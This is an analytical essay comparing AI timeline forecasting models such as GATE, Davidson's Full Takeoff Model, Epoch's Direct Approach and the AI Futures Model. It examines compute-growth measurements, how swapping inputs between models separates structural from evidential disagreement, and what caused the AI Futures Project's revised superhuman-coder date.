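GATE's imaginary planner does ask. It buys a chip if the output that the chip will eventually make possible is worth more to households than the consumption they give up today, with later consumption counting for less. The purchases change the world's stock of computing power, Q:

change in Q per year = I × H − δ × Q

I is the value of the new chips at ordinary prices, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware provides, and δ is the fraction of hardware lost each year, about 30%. Rapid expansion costs extra because factories and suppliers can't keep up. If x is the year's new computing power divided by the existing stock, the equation in *GATE* multiplies the ordinary price by

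[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

The constants a and χ determine how severe the bottleneck is, and Epoch considers values of χ above 2. If a = 1 and χ = 3, for example, the planner pays about 10% extra to add a tenth to the stock in a year, and more than four times the ordinary price to add twice the existing stock.

The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. Training compute accumulates into the largest training run. A larger run raises the share of tasks AI can do, which increases the output available for more investment. Better chip designs improve only new purchases, while better software improves every chip already in use. Compute growth in GATE therefore depends on nearly everything else in the model, including how patient households are.

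### What the measurements cover

Recent measurements of "compute growth" range from 1.7-fold to about fivefold a year, largely because they cover different quantities. The measurements below all come from Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the figures for chips, OpenAI's capacity and capital spending. The training-run trend comes from Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, and the newest figures, from November 2026, come from *Our latest work*.

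| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | Since 2020 | About 5 (90% interval 4 to 6) |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 2023 to 2025 | About 4 |
| World stock of AI chips, weighted by speed | 2025 | About 3 |
| Newly installed computing power worldwide | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7 |
| Capacity of AI chips in 8-bit arithmetic | One year, published November 2026 | 2.6 |
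| Capacity of AI chips to run AI agents | Same | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Published November 2026 | About 4 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | Published November 2026 | About 3 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 2025 | About 1.7 |

Some of these figures are consistent with each other. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that triples its spending in a year should get nearly four times the computing power. OpenAI has roughly followed this pattern. The training-run figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. Epoch also calls its estimates for individual companies more tentative than its usual data.

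The two growth rates for the same chips, 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold a year, are a problem for any model with a single measure of compute. Running agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, but GATE counts operations. If its hardware series grew 2.6-fold in a year when the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, GATE would understate the growth in "digital workers", even with a better chip count.

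OpenAI's computing power has also grown faster than the world's, which can't go on indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then only doubled each year, it would be $16 trillion in 2031, or roughly 15% of present world output.

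Epoch thinks a long period of fourfold growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. A modeller who assumes such growth is therefore also assuming that speedup, even if the model doesn't include the economy. To avoid this assumption, the modeller has to specify manually when growth slows.

Companies also have to finance their purchases, whereas GATE's planner is limited only by world output. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

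### When spending beats the forecast

Suppose the modellers had all expected the world's chip stock to double in 2025, then learned that it had tripled. Those whose models take compute growth as a fixed series would replace the old number and run the program again. Their equations for research would be no more or less plausible than before. The AI Futures Project has revised its compute series, and the change delayed its forecasts.

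The correction still involves some judgement, because one year's growth doesn't show how long the new rate will last. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then settled to growth of about 70% a year, so extending the 2023 rate would have produced forecasts that were far too high. Extrapolation can be very accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that combined capital spending for the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch had projected in February. But the quarter was already half over when Epoch made that projection, so it's a weak test of a series that runs to 2035.

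In the Full Takeoff Model, the same surprise has two possible explanations. Investors may have already woken up, which under Davidson's rule means that AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, or spending before the wake-up may grow faster than he assumed. The first explanation changes the estimate of AI's current abilities as well as the estimate of compute. The chip count can't show which explanation is right.

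Correcting GATE would require finding out why its planner bought too few chips. Supply bottlenecks might be milder than the model assumes, or full automation might need less compute than it assumes. Either change could reproduce the 2025 figure, but the two would lead to different forecasts for later years. There may also be no set of values that would reproduce that figure, because real investors don't decide as the planner does.

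In practice GATE has the opposite problem. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. (Epoch's earlier post on GATE gave nearly $20 trillion.) The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of this value under full automation. Even a huge investment can pay for itself if it makes full automation arrive sooner.

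Potlogea and Ho tried to shrink the gap with two of GATE's optional modules. The first makes research look a tenth as productive to the planner, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. It barely changed initial investment, probably because it doesn't change the return on chips. They then added the second, a 50% chance that automation would stall at 30% of tasks, and investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above anything observed. They suggest other causes, such as fear of regulation or conformism among investors, but cannot identify the main one. They accept that GATE may be misspecified in ways that investors can see.

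The GATE paper also treats the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This is a fair reading if the planner is a standard for what people should do, since people can fall short of a standard without refuting it. But GATE also produces dates for automation, and those dates depend on people actually investing as much as the planner does.

The gap could even widen if the tripling in 2025 shows that chip supply bottlenecks are mild, because the modeller should then lower a or χ. Chips would cost the planner less, and it would probably spend even more at the start. A change that improves one prediction but worsens another suggests that the investment equation itself is wrong.

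### Two growth rates in one forecast

A fixed growth rate can still be hard to choose when sources disagree. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed two regulatory thresholds. Its median estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models (90% interval 103 to 306) above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and 81 models (90% interval 45 to 148) above 10^26, the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework.

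To get these numbers, they project total AI compute and assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, then count the models above each threshold.

For the growth of total compute, they had two sources. The compute used to train the notable models in Epoch's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. They extend this to all AI compute by assuming that the split between training and running models stayed roughly constant. A 2024 analysis by Dean instead multiplies three projected rates: 1.35-fold growth in the number of chips, 1.65-fold growth in their efficiency, and 1.5-fold growth in the share of this capacity that goes to AI. The result is about 3.4-fold growth a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight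 because his analysis was more detailed:

(6.3 + 3 × 3.4) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They call this weighting subjective and show results for other weightings in an appendix. The disagreement is evidential, since both rates are values for the same parameter in the same equations and a reliable count of AI compute would settle it. Over four years, 3.4-fold annual growth multiplies total compute by about 134, 6.3-fold growth by about 1,575, and the blended rate by about 280.

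The forecast's uncertainty intervals also leave out much of this disagreement. Kumar and Manning add random variation to the growth rate with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above 4.1, so the simulations almost never draw a rate that high, even though Kumar and Manning gave it a quarter of the weight.

Later measurements can replace part of the guess. Dean's first two rates imply that AI computing capacity grows about 2.25-fold a year, while Epoch estimates that it tripled in 2025. If his figure for the share going to AI also held, total AI compute would have grown about 4.5-fold that year. That is close to the blended rate, but it isn't evidence for the weights, because this calculation didn't use them.

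### If compute growth slows

Even forecasters who agree on the compute series can disagree about what it does to algorithms, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. They treat METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute and use the growth law described earlier, with experiment compute as R. Algorithmic efficiency then soon settles into growing r times as fast as experiment compute, where r = λ/φ. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions,

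growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

with all growth rates in logarithms. The number γ describes how much the horizon lengthens when training compute rises and algorithms stay the same. They estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. Under this equation, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. The assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because extra AI researchers contribute nothing unless they have more compute for experiments.

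To check whether γ is constant, they compared smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods hardly differ across sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after they accounted for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for models that had too little training data for their size. The test supports the assumed link between compute and time horizons, but it does not show whether algorithms depend on compute.

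Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and kept growth at the 2029–30 rate afterwards. In this forecast, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued, because more of the wait falls in the slow period. They also found weak evidence in the model families that returns to compute diminish at larger scales. When they allow for this, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

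Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little. If labour has about two thirds of the weight in research, as estimates for OpenAI suggest, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%. This calculation leaves out AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the staff. How much they would help depends on whether the compute available for experiments limits research.

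Whitfill and colleagues don't report the opposite case, in which algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute, but it can be calculated from their figures. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, a natural-log rate of 1.27. If horizons double every seven months, as in the 2019–2025 trend they use, training compute must be growing about 3.9-fold a year, a log rate of 1.35. Halving the log rate of compute growth while algorithms keep improving at the same rate reduces the log growth rate of effective compute from 2.62 to 1.94. Horizon growth then falls by about 26% instead of 50%.

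For a milestone four years away on the old trend, this means a wait of about 5.4 years, compared with eight if algorithms depend entirely on compute. If compute stopped growing, horizons would still double every fourteen or fifteen months, whereas under the original assumption their growth would fall towards zero. The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 3.61 in log units. With compute growth held at 1.35, the reduction would be 33% at the low end of this interval and 14% at the high end, instead of 26%.

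Both calculations also take the compute path as given. With an investment rule like Davidson's or GATE's, more capable AI would attract more investment in chips, which might offset part of the slowdown.

Compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so data from that period can't show how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Algorithms may have improved because researchers had more compute, or they may have improved independently. The two explanations lead to different predictions only if compute growth changes. If the leading companies run out of spare chips to buy within a few years, as Epoch expects, forecasters will be able to see whether algorithmic progress slows as well.

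## Running models on each other's inputs

Forecasters may have to wait years, until compute growth slows, to learn how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. They can examine many other disagreements now by running one model on another's inputs. Any gap between the models' forecasts that remains when they share inputs is structural. A full test of two models takes four runs, because each model has to run on both sets of inputs.

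### Setting up the four runs

The modeller first chooses an event whose date both models predict and summarises both results in the same way, then converts the inputs into each model's units. For example, one forecaster may expect the compute needed for a fixed task to halve every 1.6 years, while the other's model takes algorithmic progress in powers of ten per year. A halving is about 0.3 powers of ten, so the converted input is 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19 powers of ten per year.

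Call the models A and B and their usual inputs a and b, so that A(b) is the forecast from model A with B's inputs. The four results give three quantities:

evidence effect in A = A(b) − A(a)

structure effect with inputs a = B(a) − A(a)

interaction = [B(b) − B(a)] − [A(b) − A(a)]

The interaction measures how much the evidence effect changes when model B replaces model A. The three quantities add up to the gap between the original forecasts, B(b) − A(a). Since some inputs are guesses, the evidence effect can include differences in judgement as well as in data.

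Suppose a capability is ten doublings of the time horizon away. In model A, every doubling takes as long as the first. In model B, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so all ten together take (1 − 0.9^10)/0.1, or about 6.5, times as long as the first. One forecaster thinks the first doubling will take 7 months, and the other thinks 4. The table gives the wait in months.

| | First doubling takes 7 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
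|---|---|---|
| Model A: constant doubling time | 70 | 40 |
| Model B: each doubling 10% shorter | 45.6 | 26.1 |

### Why the order matters

Moving from model A with a 7-month doubling time to model B with a 4-month doubling time shortens the wait by 43.9 months. If the modeller changes the doubling time first, the wait drops from 70 to 40 months, so evidence accounts for 30 months of the reduction and structure for the other 13.9. If the modeller changes the model first, structure accounts for 24.4 months and evidence for 19.5.

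Made separately, the two changes would save 30 and 24.4 months. Their sum is about 10.5 months more than the two changes save together. They overlap because both shorten the later doublings. In model A, the tenth doubling takes 7 months with the slower input, and the faster input saves 3 of them. In model B, it takes only 2.7 months with the slower input, so the faster input saves little more than one month. Neither model determines how to divide the overlap between the two changes, so no single split is correct.

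A common solution is to average each change's effect over the possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. With two changes, this splits the overlap equally, so evidence accounts for 24.8 months and structure for 19.2. With three changes, there are six possible orders, and calculating the averages requires eight runs.

Shapley values always add up to the whole gap and don't depend on which change the modeller makes first. But they are a way of dividing up the gap, and can mislead someone who wants to know how a new measurement would change their forecast. If a forecaster keeps model A and adopts the 4-month doubling time, the wait shrinks by 30 months, not by the Shapley value of 24.8.

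The size of the interaction also depends on the units. The faster input cuts the wait by 43% in both models, and switching to model B cuts it by 35% with either input, so the example has no interaction when measured in percentages. It's therefore best to publish all four results, which lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

### Tournament forecasts in two models

Few published comparisons of AI forecasts fill all four cells, but several fill two or three. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. A few of the questions resembled inputs to AI forecasting models. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the institute, puts the answers into an interactive version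 of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which combines the threshold from scaling laws with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* does the same with Ajeya Cotra's model.

| Model | Source of the replaced inputs | Median date for transformative AI | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
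| Direct Approach | Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 66% |
| Direct Approach | Experts | 2052 | 49% | 74% |
| Biological anchors | Cotra | 2050 | 46% | 78% |
| Biological anchors | Superforecasters | About 2090 | About 20% | About 60% |

In the Direct Approach, the superforecasters' inputs make the median 29 years later. The largest cause is slower growth in spending on the biggest training run. Epoch assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Slower algorithmic progress has almost as large an effect. The level of current spending barely affects the median, so the superforecasters' low forecast for it makes little difference. They predicted that the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute, but Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was already about $50 million in August 2022, two months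 before the tournament closed.

Some of this gap exists because Epoch used a December 2022 analysis of algorithmic progress and 2023 studies of training costs, which the forecasters couldn't have seen. But the forecasters also disagreed with Epoch about what past growth implies. Several teams noted that extending past trends would give higher numbers than their medians, and they expected growth to slow. Epoch's defaults continued the trends, though Epoch did not present them as its staff's considered view. Newer data would have corrected the forecasters' starting point but would not have settled how long the growth would last.

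The tournament also shows that swapping inputs can leave much of a disagreement unexplained. The Direct Approach gives a 76% probability of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch's inputs and 53% with the superforecasters' inputs. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Replacing the inputs therefore closes 23 of the 72 percentage points between Epoch's result and the superforecasters' own opinion. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65%, while their direct answer was 16%.

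Different definitions may explain part of the remaining gap. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, whereas the Direct Approach estimates when AI will be able to produce humanlike text at length. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13%, for cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, but this is still far below 53%. They may have thought that AI needs much more compute than Epoch assumed, or that compute alone would not be enough. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the tournament had no question on the compute requirement and the forecasters had no model of their own to run.

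Their direct answers are also somewhat unreliable. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than the 3.75% they gave for 2070. This is a reason not to treat 3.75% as precise, but inconsistencies this small can't explain a gap of almost 50 points.

The 25 years between 2065 and 2090 reflect differences in two inputs as well as in structure, even though both models ran on forecasts from the same superforecasters. Hadshar replaced the hardware prices in Cotra's model. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, but the superforecasters' answers implied 4.1 years. At the slower rate, a fixed budget buys about a fifteenth as much compute after 25 years. Epoch's model kept its own hardware projections because its nearest input covered only gains from specialised chips. Each model also kept its own compute requirement.

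The size of the gap also depends on the statistic. With superforecaster inputs, the two models' medians are 25 years apart, but their probabilities by 2100 differ by only about 6 percentage points. The probability in the Direct Approach with these inputs rises by less than one point a year between 2050 and 2070, so a modest change in the probability moves the median by many years.

The forecast for algorithmic progress has opposite effects in the two models because it replaces a different assumption in each. The superforecasters expected the compute needed for a fixed task to halve every 1.6 years. This was slower than Epoch's default of about nine months, so it delayed the date in the Direct Approach. Cotra had assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, so the same forecast brought the date forward in her model.

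### The Full Takeoff Model with newer inputs

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is a clearer example of a forecast changing while its equations stay the same. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 rerun by John Crox, who replaced old growth rates with Epoch's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch measured 10.7-fold annual growth, combining a 3.6-fold rise in compute with a threefold rise in algorithmic efficiency. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra and Davidson had expected to improve by only about 30% a year.

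A 10.7-fold yearly increase covers the same number of powers of ten 1.85 times (log 10.7 / log 3.6) as fast as a 3.6-fold increase. Without feedback from AI research, the 18 years from 2022 to the model's original date of 2040 would therefore shrink to slightly under ten, giving about 2032. Crox's actual result was around 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the old forecasts look prescient.

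This gives the growth rates too much credit. Crox also reduced the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations. The rerun was therefore a small cross test of two inputs within one model, and all four results are available. The original inputs gave 2040. Faster growth alone gave late 2034, the lower requirement alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028. (The figure of 2030 is an average across faster and slower scenarios.)

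In whole years, faster growth brings the date forward by six years if it is changed first and four if it is changed second. The lower requirement brings it forward by eight years if changed first and six if changed second. Averaged over the two orders, the requirement accounts for seven years of the twelve-year shift and growth for five.

The growth input is also much better supported than the new requirement, because Epoch measured growth, at least approximately. To get the requirement, Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then extrapolated to 100% using the spacing between automation levels in the Full Takeoff Model, which he was updating. He acknowledged that the guess was hard to ground in data. Seven of the twelve years therefore depend mainly on his judgement of what AI could do in 2024, extrapolated with that model.

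Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, and the tournament's question on algorithms also used ImageNet. Astral Codex Ten reports that progress varies about tenfold depending on whether researchers measure an easy or a hard task. The tournament's answers may have been reasonable forecasts for image recognition but poor inputs for a model of frontier AI. Hadshar adjusted the tournament's figure for this difference and found little effect on the results from Cotra's model, though the adjustment assumed, as Cotra had, that progress is slower on broader tasks.

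### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published forecasts from the same model, so any difference between their results comes from their inputs. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the median date for an automated coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs and late 2030 with Lifland's. Kokotajlo then added about a year, mostly out of caution, which moved his forecast to 2030, and Lifland moved his to mid-2032.

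The adjustments widened the gap by about half a year, so a test of the inputs should compare the unadjusted results. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model's, but he moved his date later and wrote that he was mostly deferring to the model.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon. After new measurements, Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder became mid-2028, and Lifland's mid-2030. They agreed more closely about the evidence than this two-year gap suggests. If ten doublings remained at a constant pace, the half-month difference would put their dates only five months apart.

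Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which on a simple exponential trend would have taken nearly nine months at his old pace and a little over six at his new one, so the effect again depends on which change is applied first. He lowered the requirement because he had revised his view of what a given time horizon means in practice, whereas the shorter doubling time followed fairly directly from METR's data.

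The same forecasters can also use two different models. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) presents two models of when a superhuman coder will arrive. One extends METR's time-horizon trend. The other starts from progress on a benchmark and adds time for the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland's median was 2027 with the time-horizon model and 2028 with the benchmark model, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic got 2027 from both. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used only the benchmark model, and their combined median was 2032.

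For these forecasters, changing the model moved the median by at most a year, while changing the forecaster within the benchmark model moved it by up to five years. The choice of model had more effect on the upper ends of their ranges. Lifland's 80% interval ended in 2039 with the time-horizon model and after 2050 with the benchmark model. Each forecaster chose inputs separately for the two models, so someone who already had a date in mind could choose inputs that produce it in both, which would make the effect of model structure look too small.

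### Two curves and two growth rates

Kokotajlo's December 2025 runs come close to fully testing one disputed assumption, whether the time horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially. Each doubling takes equally long in an exponential trend, while doublings get shorter in a superexponential trend even without help from AI researchers. He ran the model with both curves at his usual doubling time, then ran the exponential curve with the shorter doubling time seen in recent METR data. The table gives his dates for an automated coder.

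| Growth of the time horizon | Kokotajlo's usual doubling time | Recent doubling time of about 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 | No published run |
| Exponential | 2034 | 2030 |

At the usual pace, switching to the exponential curve delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years. Then switching to the faster recent pace brings it forward by four. A forecaster who made both changes would therefore publish a date only a year after Kokotajlo's. A reader might reasonably conclude that the two forecasters nearly agreed, even though they disagreed about both the shape of the curve and how fast the horizon was currently growing.

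The missing run can't be calculated by adding the two effects. Bringing the 2029 date forward by four years gives 2025, but Kokotajlo ran the model in the last days of 2025, when no automated coder existed. The two effects must therefore interact strongly. A rough alternative is to assume that the faster pace shortens the wait by the same percentage under both curves. Counting from the end of 2025 to the middle of each forecast year, the exponential wait falls from 8.5 years to 4.5. The same percentage cut would reduce the superexponential wait from 3.5 years to about 1.9, giving an automated coder in late 2027.

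That is only a guess, because other processes in the model keep its results from changing in proportion to its inputs. On a simple exponential trend, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would cut the wait by 27%, but Kokotajlo's wait fell by nearly half. A likely reason is that the faster run finishes before the years in which the model assumes slower compute growth. Those years would matter less on a superexponential curve that already finishes in 2029.

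His April 2026 forecast of mid-2028 can't fill the empty cell either, because by then he had not only adopted the 4-month doubling time but also lowered the required horizon to one year and included data from newer AI systems. Filling the cell would require rerunning the December version with only the doubling time changed.

Even that run would have a problem, because Kokotajlo doubted he should keep the required horizon fixed when switching curves. Model B from the example shows why. Its first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, so the first ten doublings take 26 months and the next ten take only nine. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The AI Futures Project prefers this kind of curve because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

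In model A, which has a constant doubling time, the second ten doublings take another 40 months. Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder might need a horizon of one month or one of 100 years, a difference of roughly ten doublings. This uncertainty changes the forecast arrival date by more than three years with the exponential curve, but by less than one with the superexponential curve. A forecaster who switched to the exponential curve might therefore want to reconsider the required horizon instead of copying the number used with the superexponential curve, where it hardly mattered.

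The pace and the curve may not be separate choices either. A recent acceleration could be an early sign of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo thought it more likely that the acceleration came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and that they could not keep expanding it so quickly. If he was wrong, the evidence for the faster pace also supports the steeper curve, and the run that combines the recent pace with an exponential curve makes two assumptions that don't fit together.

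### Inputs without a counterpart

Two models can be tested on each other's inputs only if each has a place for them, and sometimes one doesn't. Crox's estimate of how much AI research could be automated fits into the Full Takeoff Model because AI does a share of the research tasks in that model. In GATE, spending drives research, so the estimate has no place in the research equation. Greenblatt had a related problem when he reviewed GATE, because he couldn't tell which of its parameters differed from those in earlier models.

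Translation is harder still between the AI Futures Model and a simplified version of it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces 33 parameters with eight. It has no time horizon and no separate measure of research taste. Instead, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

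E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

In the AI Futures Model, one parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR reports that changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simplified model has no equivalent parameter, because its AI progress has no superexponential trend of its own. A modeller could try to imitate the parameter by raising v, but v describes how useful each gain in effective compute is for automation, not how much effective compute each longer horizon requires. A single value of v could match a steepening horizon trend for a few years and then diverge from it.

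The simplified model also has no date for an automated coder, because f approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, automation of coding reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. For the simplified model, METR instead reports the date of 99% automation of AI research, with a median in 2032. A 99.9% threshold would be just as defensible, but reaching it would take about 32 to 16,000 times as much effective compute, depending on which of METR's plausible values of v is correct. Part of any difference between METR's date and one for an automated coder therefore comes from the choice of threshold.

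METR concludes from the simplified model that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The similar dates partly support this, because the simplified model omits several things that make the original fast. But METR took its parameters partly from other forecasting models and from asking around, and its compute series after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's. METR did not run both models on matched inputs, and could not have done so for the time-horizon parameters.

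When two models' parameters don't correspond, modellers can fit both models to the same observation instead of converting one set of parameters into the other. Coding uplift is a promising observation to use. In METR's simplified model, automating a share f of the work speeds up researchers by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so its assumed range of 25% to 50% for January 2026 implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2. The AI Futures Model also produces an uplift, so a reliable measurement could set the starting point of both models. But the measurement would have to cover the same work for both, because METR's f includes research planning, while the AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately.

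A single measurement would determine today's f but not v. Under METR's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation could require effective compute to grow 4.5-fold or 67-fold, and both values could fit the same uplift in January 2026. Repeated studies over several years would show how quickly uplift grows as AI improves. Kokotajlo also wanted such data, and wrote that once he had a reliable uplift trend he would re-estimate his parameters to fit it and perhaps rebuild the model around uplift instead of time horizons.

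## Replacing a model part by part

A group that replaces its own forecasting model can change the old model into the new one part by part and record how much each change moves the forecast. The AI Futures Project published such a breakdown in December 2025, when its AI Futures Model replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, released that April. With all inputs at their medians and superexponential growth in time horizons, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted it in December 2031.

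### How the AI 2027 model reached its date

The breakdown covers the simpler of the two April models, which extends METR's time-horizon trend. The model's target is met when a company can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI coders as it has research engineers, with each coder finishing tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

In AI 2027, Lifland starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His median estimate of the time horizon required for a superhuman coder is ten years of working time, or 20,000 hours, which is a little over 16 doublings away. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. If growth is superexponential, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and all of them together take about 37 months. The model adds four months for making the AI fast and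 cheap enough, then subtracts about one because companies' internal systems are better than the public ones METR tests.

The result is about 40 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Half of that pace comes from compute and half from algorithms, and AI multiplies the algorithmic half by a factor that rises from roughly 1.1 to 8.5 on the way to a superhuman coder. A rough calculation with these medians shortens the 40 months to about 20, which gives a date around the end of 2026, close to the published one. Without help from AI, the date would be around the middle of 2028.

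### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project attributes one year of the delay to new parameter estimates, two to a smaller effect of early research automation, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to modelling experiment compute. The table splits the year from new parameter estimates in two because only some of it comes from an observation.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
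|---|---|---|
| Measured 80% time horizons grew more slowly than the old inputs implied | 0.6 years | New evidence |
| Other parameter estimates | About 0.4 years | Mostly revised judgement |
| Early AI speeds up research less | About 2 years | Missing diminishing returns, a bug, and a less optimistic speed-up |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year | Revised projection |
| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | About 1 year | Changed equation |

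Even the 0.6-year figure depends on the choice of measurements. The group used only horizons for 80% reliability. It notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50% reliability, but the figure doesn't include that result.

The largest part combines two problems with early automation. The first is that the old model left out diminishing returns. In that model, a permanent doubling of research productivity sped up software progress forever, whereas under the growth law that most other models use, it gives only a fixed lead. If efficiency normally triples each year and r is 1, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually puts software about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been.

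The second problem is how much AI helps before it can replace programmers. The group meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the speed-up factor minus one and rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the gain should be the geometric mean of those two values, about 0.87, which makes the factor 1.87. But the program interpolated the factor itself, from 1.1 to 8.5, and got 3.06. Since AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, the overall pace at that point was about twice the 2024 pace instead of 1.4 times. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a reply to the pseudonymous critic who found the bug, reports that fixing this bug alone makes the old model's median date nine months later. In the new model, the speed-up from early AI is even smaller than under the intended formula.

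The slower series for compute and staff reflect a judgement about how long present growth can last. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that investment in chips can't keep growing at its recent pace unless AI has automated a great deal. He expects hiring to slow for a similar reason. He thought Anthropic's research staff might be tripling each year, a rate that could not continue into the 2030s.

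The old model also treated labour as the only input to software research. The new model adds compute as an input, so the available compute limits how much additional AI coders can speed up the research.

### Did modelling outweigh evidence?

The group says its modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. The group's own breakdown supports this for the model's date. Even if all the parameter updates and the new compute and staff series count as evidence, they explain only two of the five years. The other three come from changed equations and corrected errors.

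Corrections to the old model changed its forecast substantially before the new model existed. According to the AI Futures Project, addressing problems raised by two outside critics, and a few smaller ones it found itself, moved the median of the old model's simulations from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift is almost half of the gap between the old and new models' medians, and it came mainly from revising the equations.

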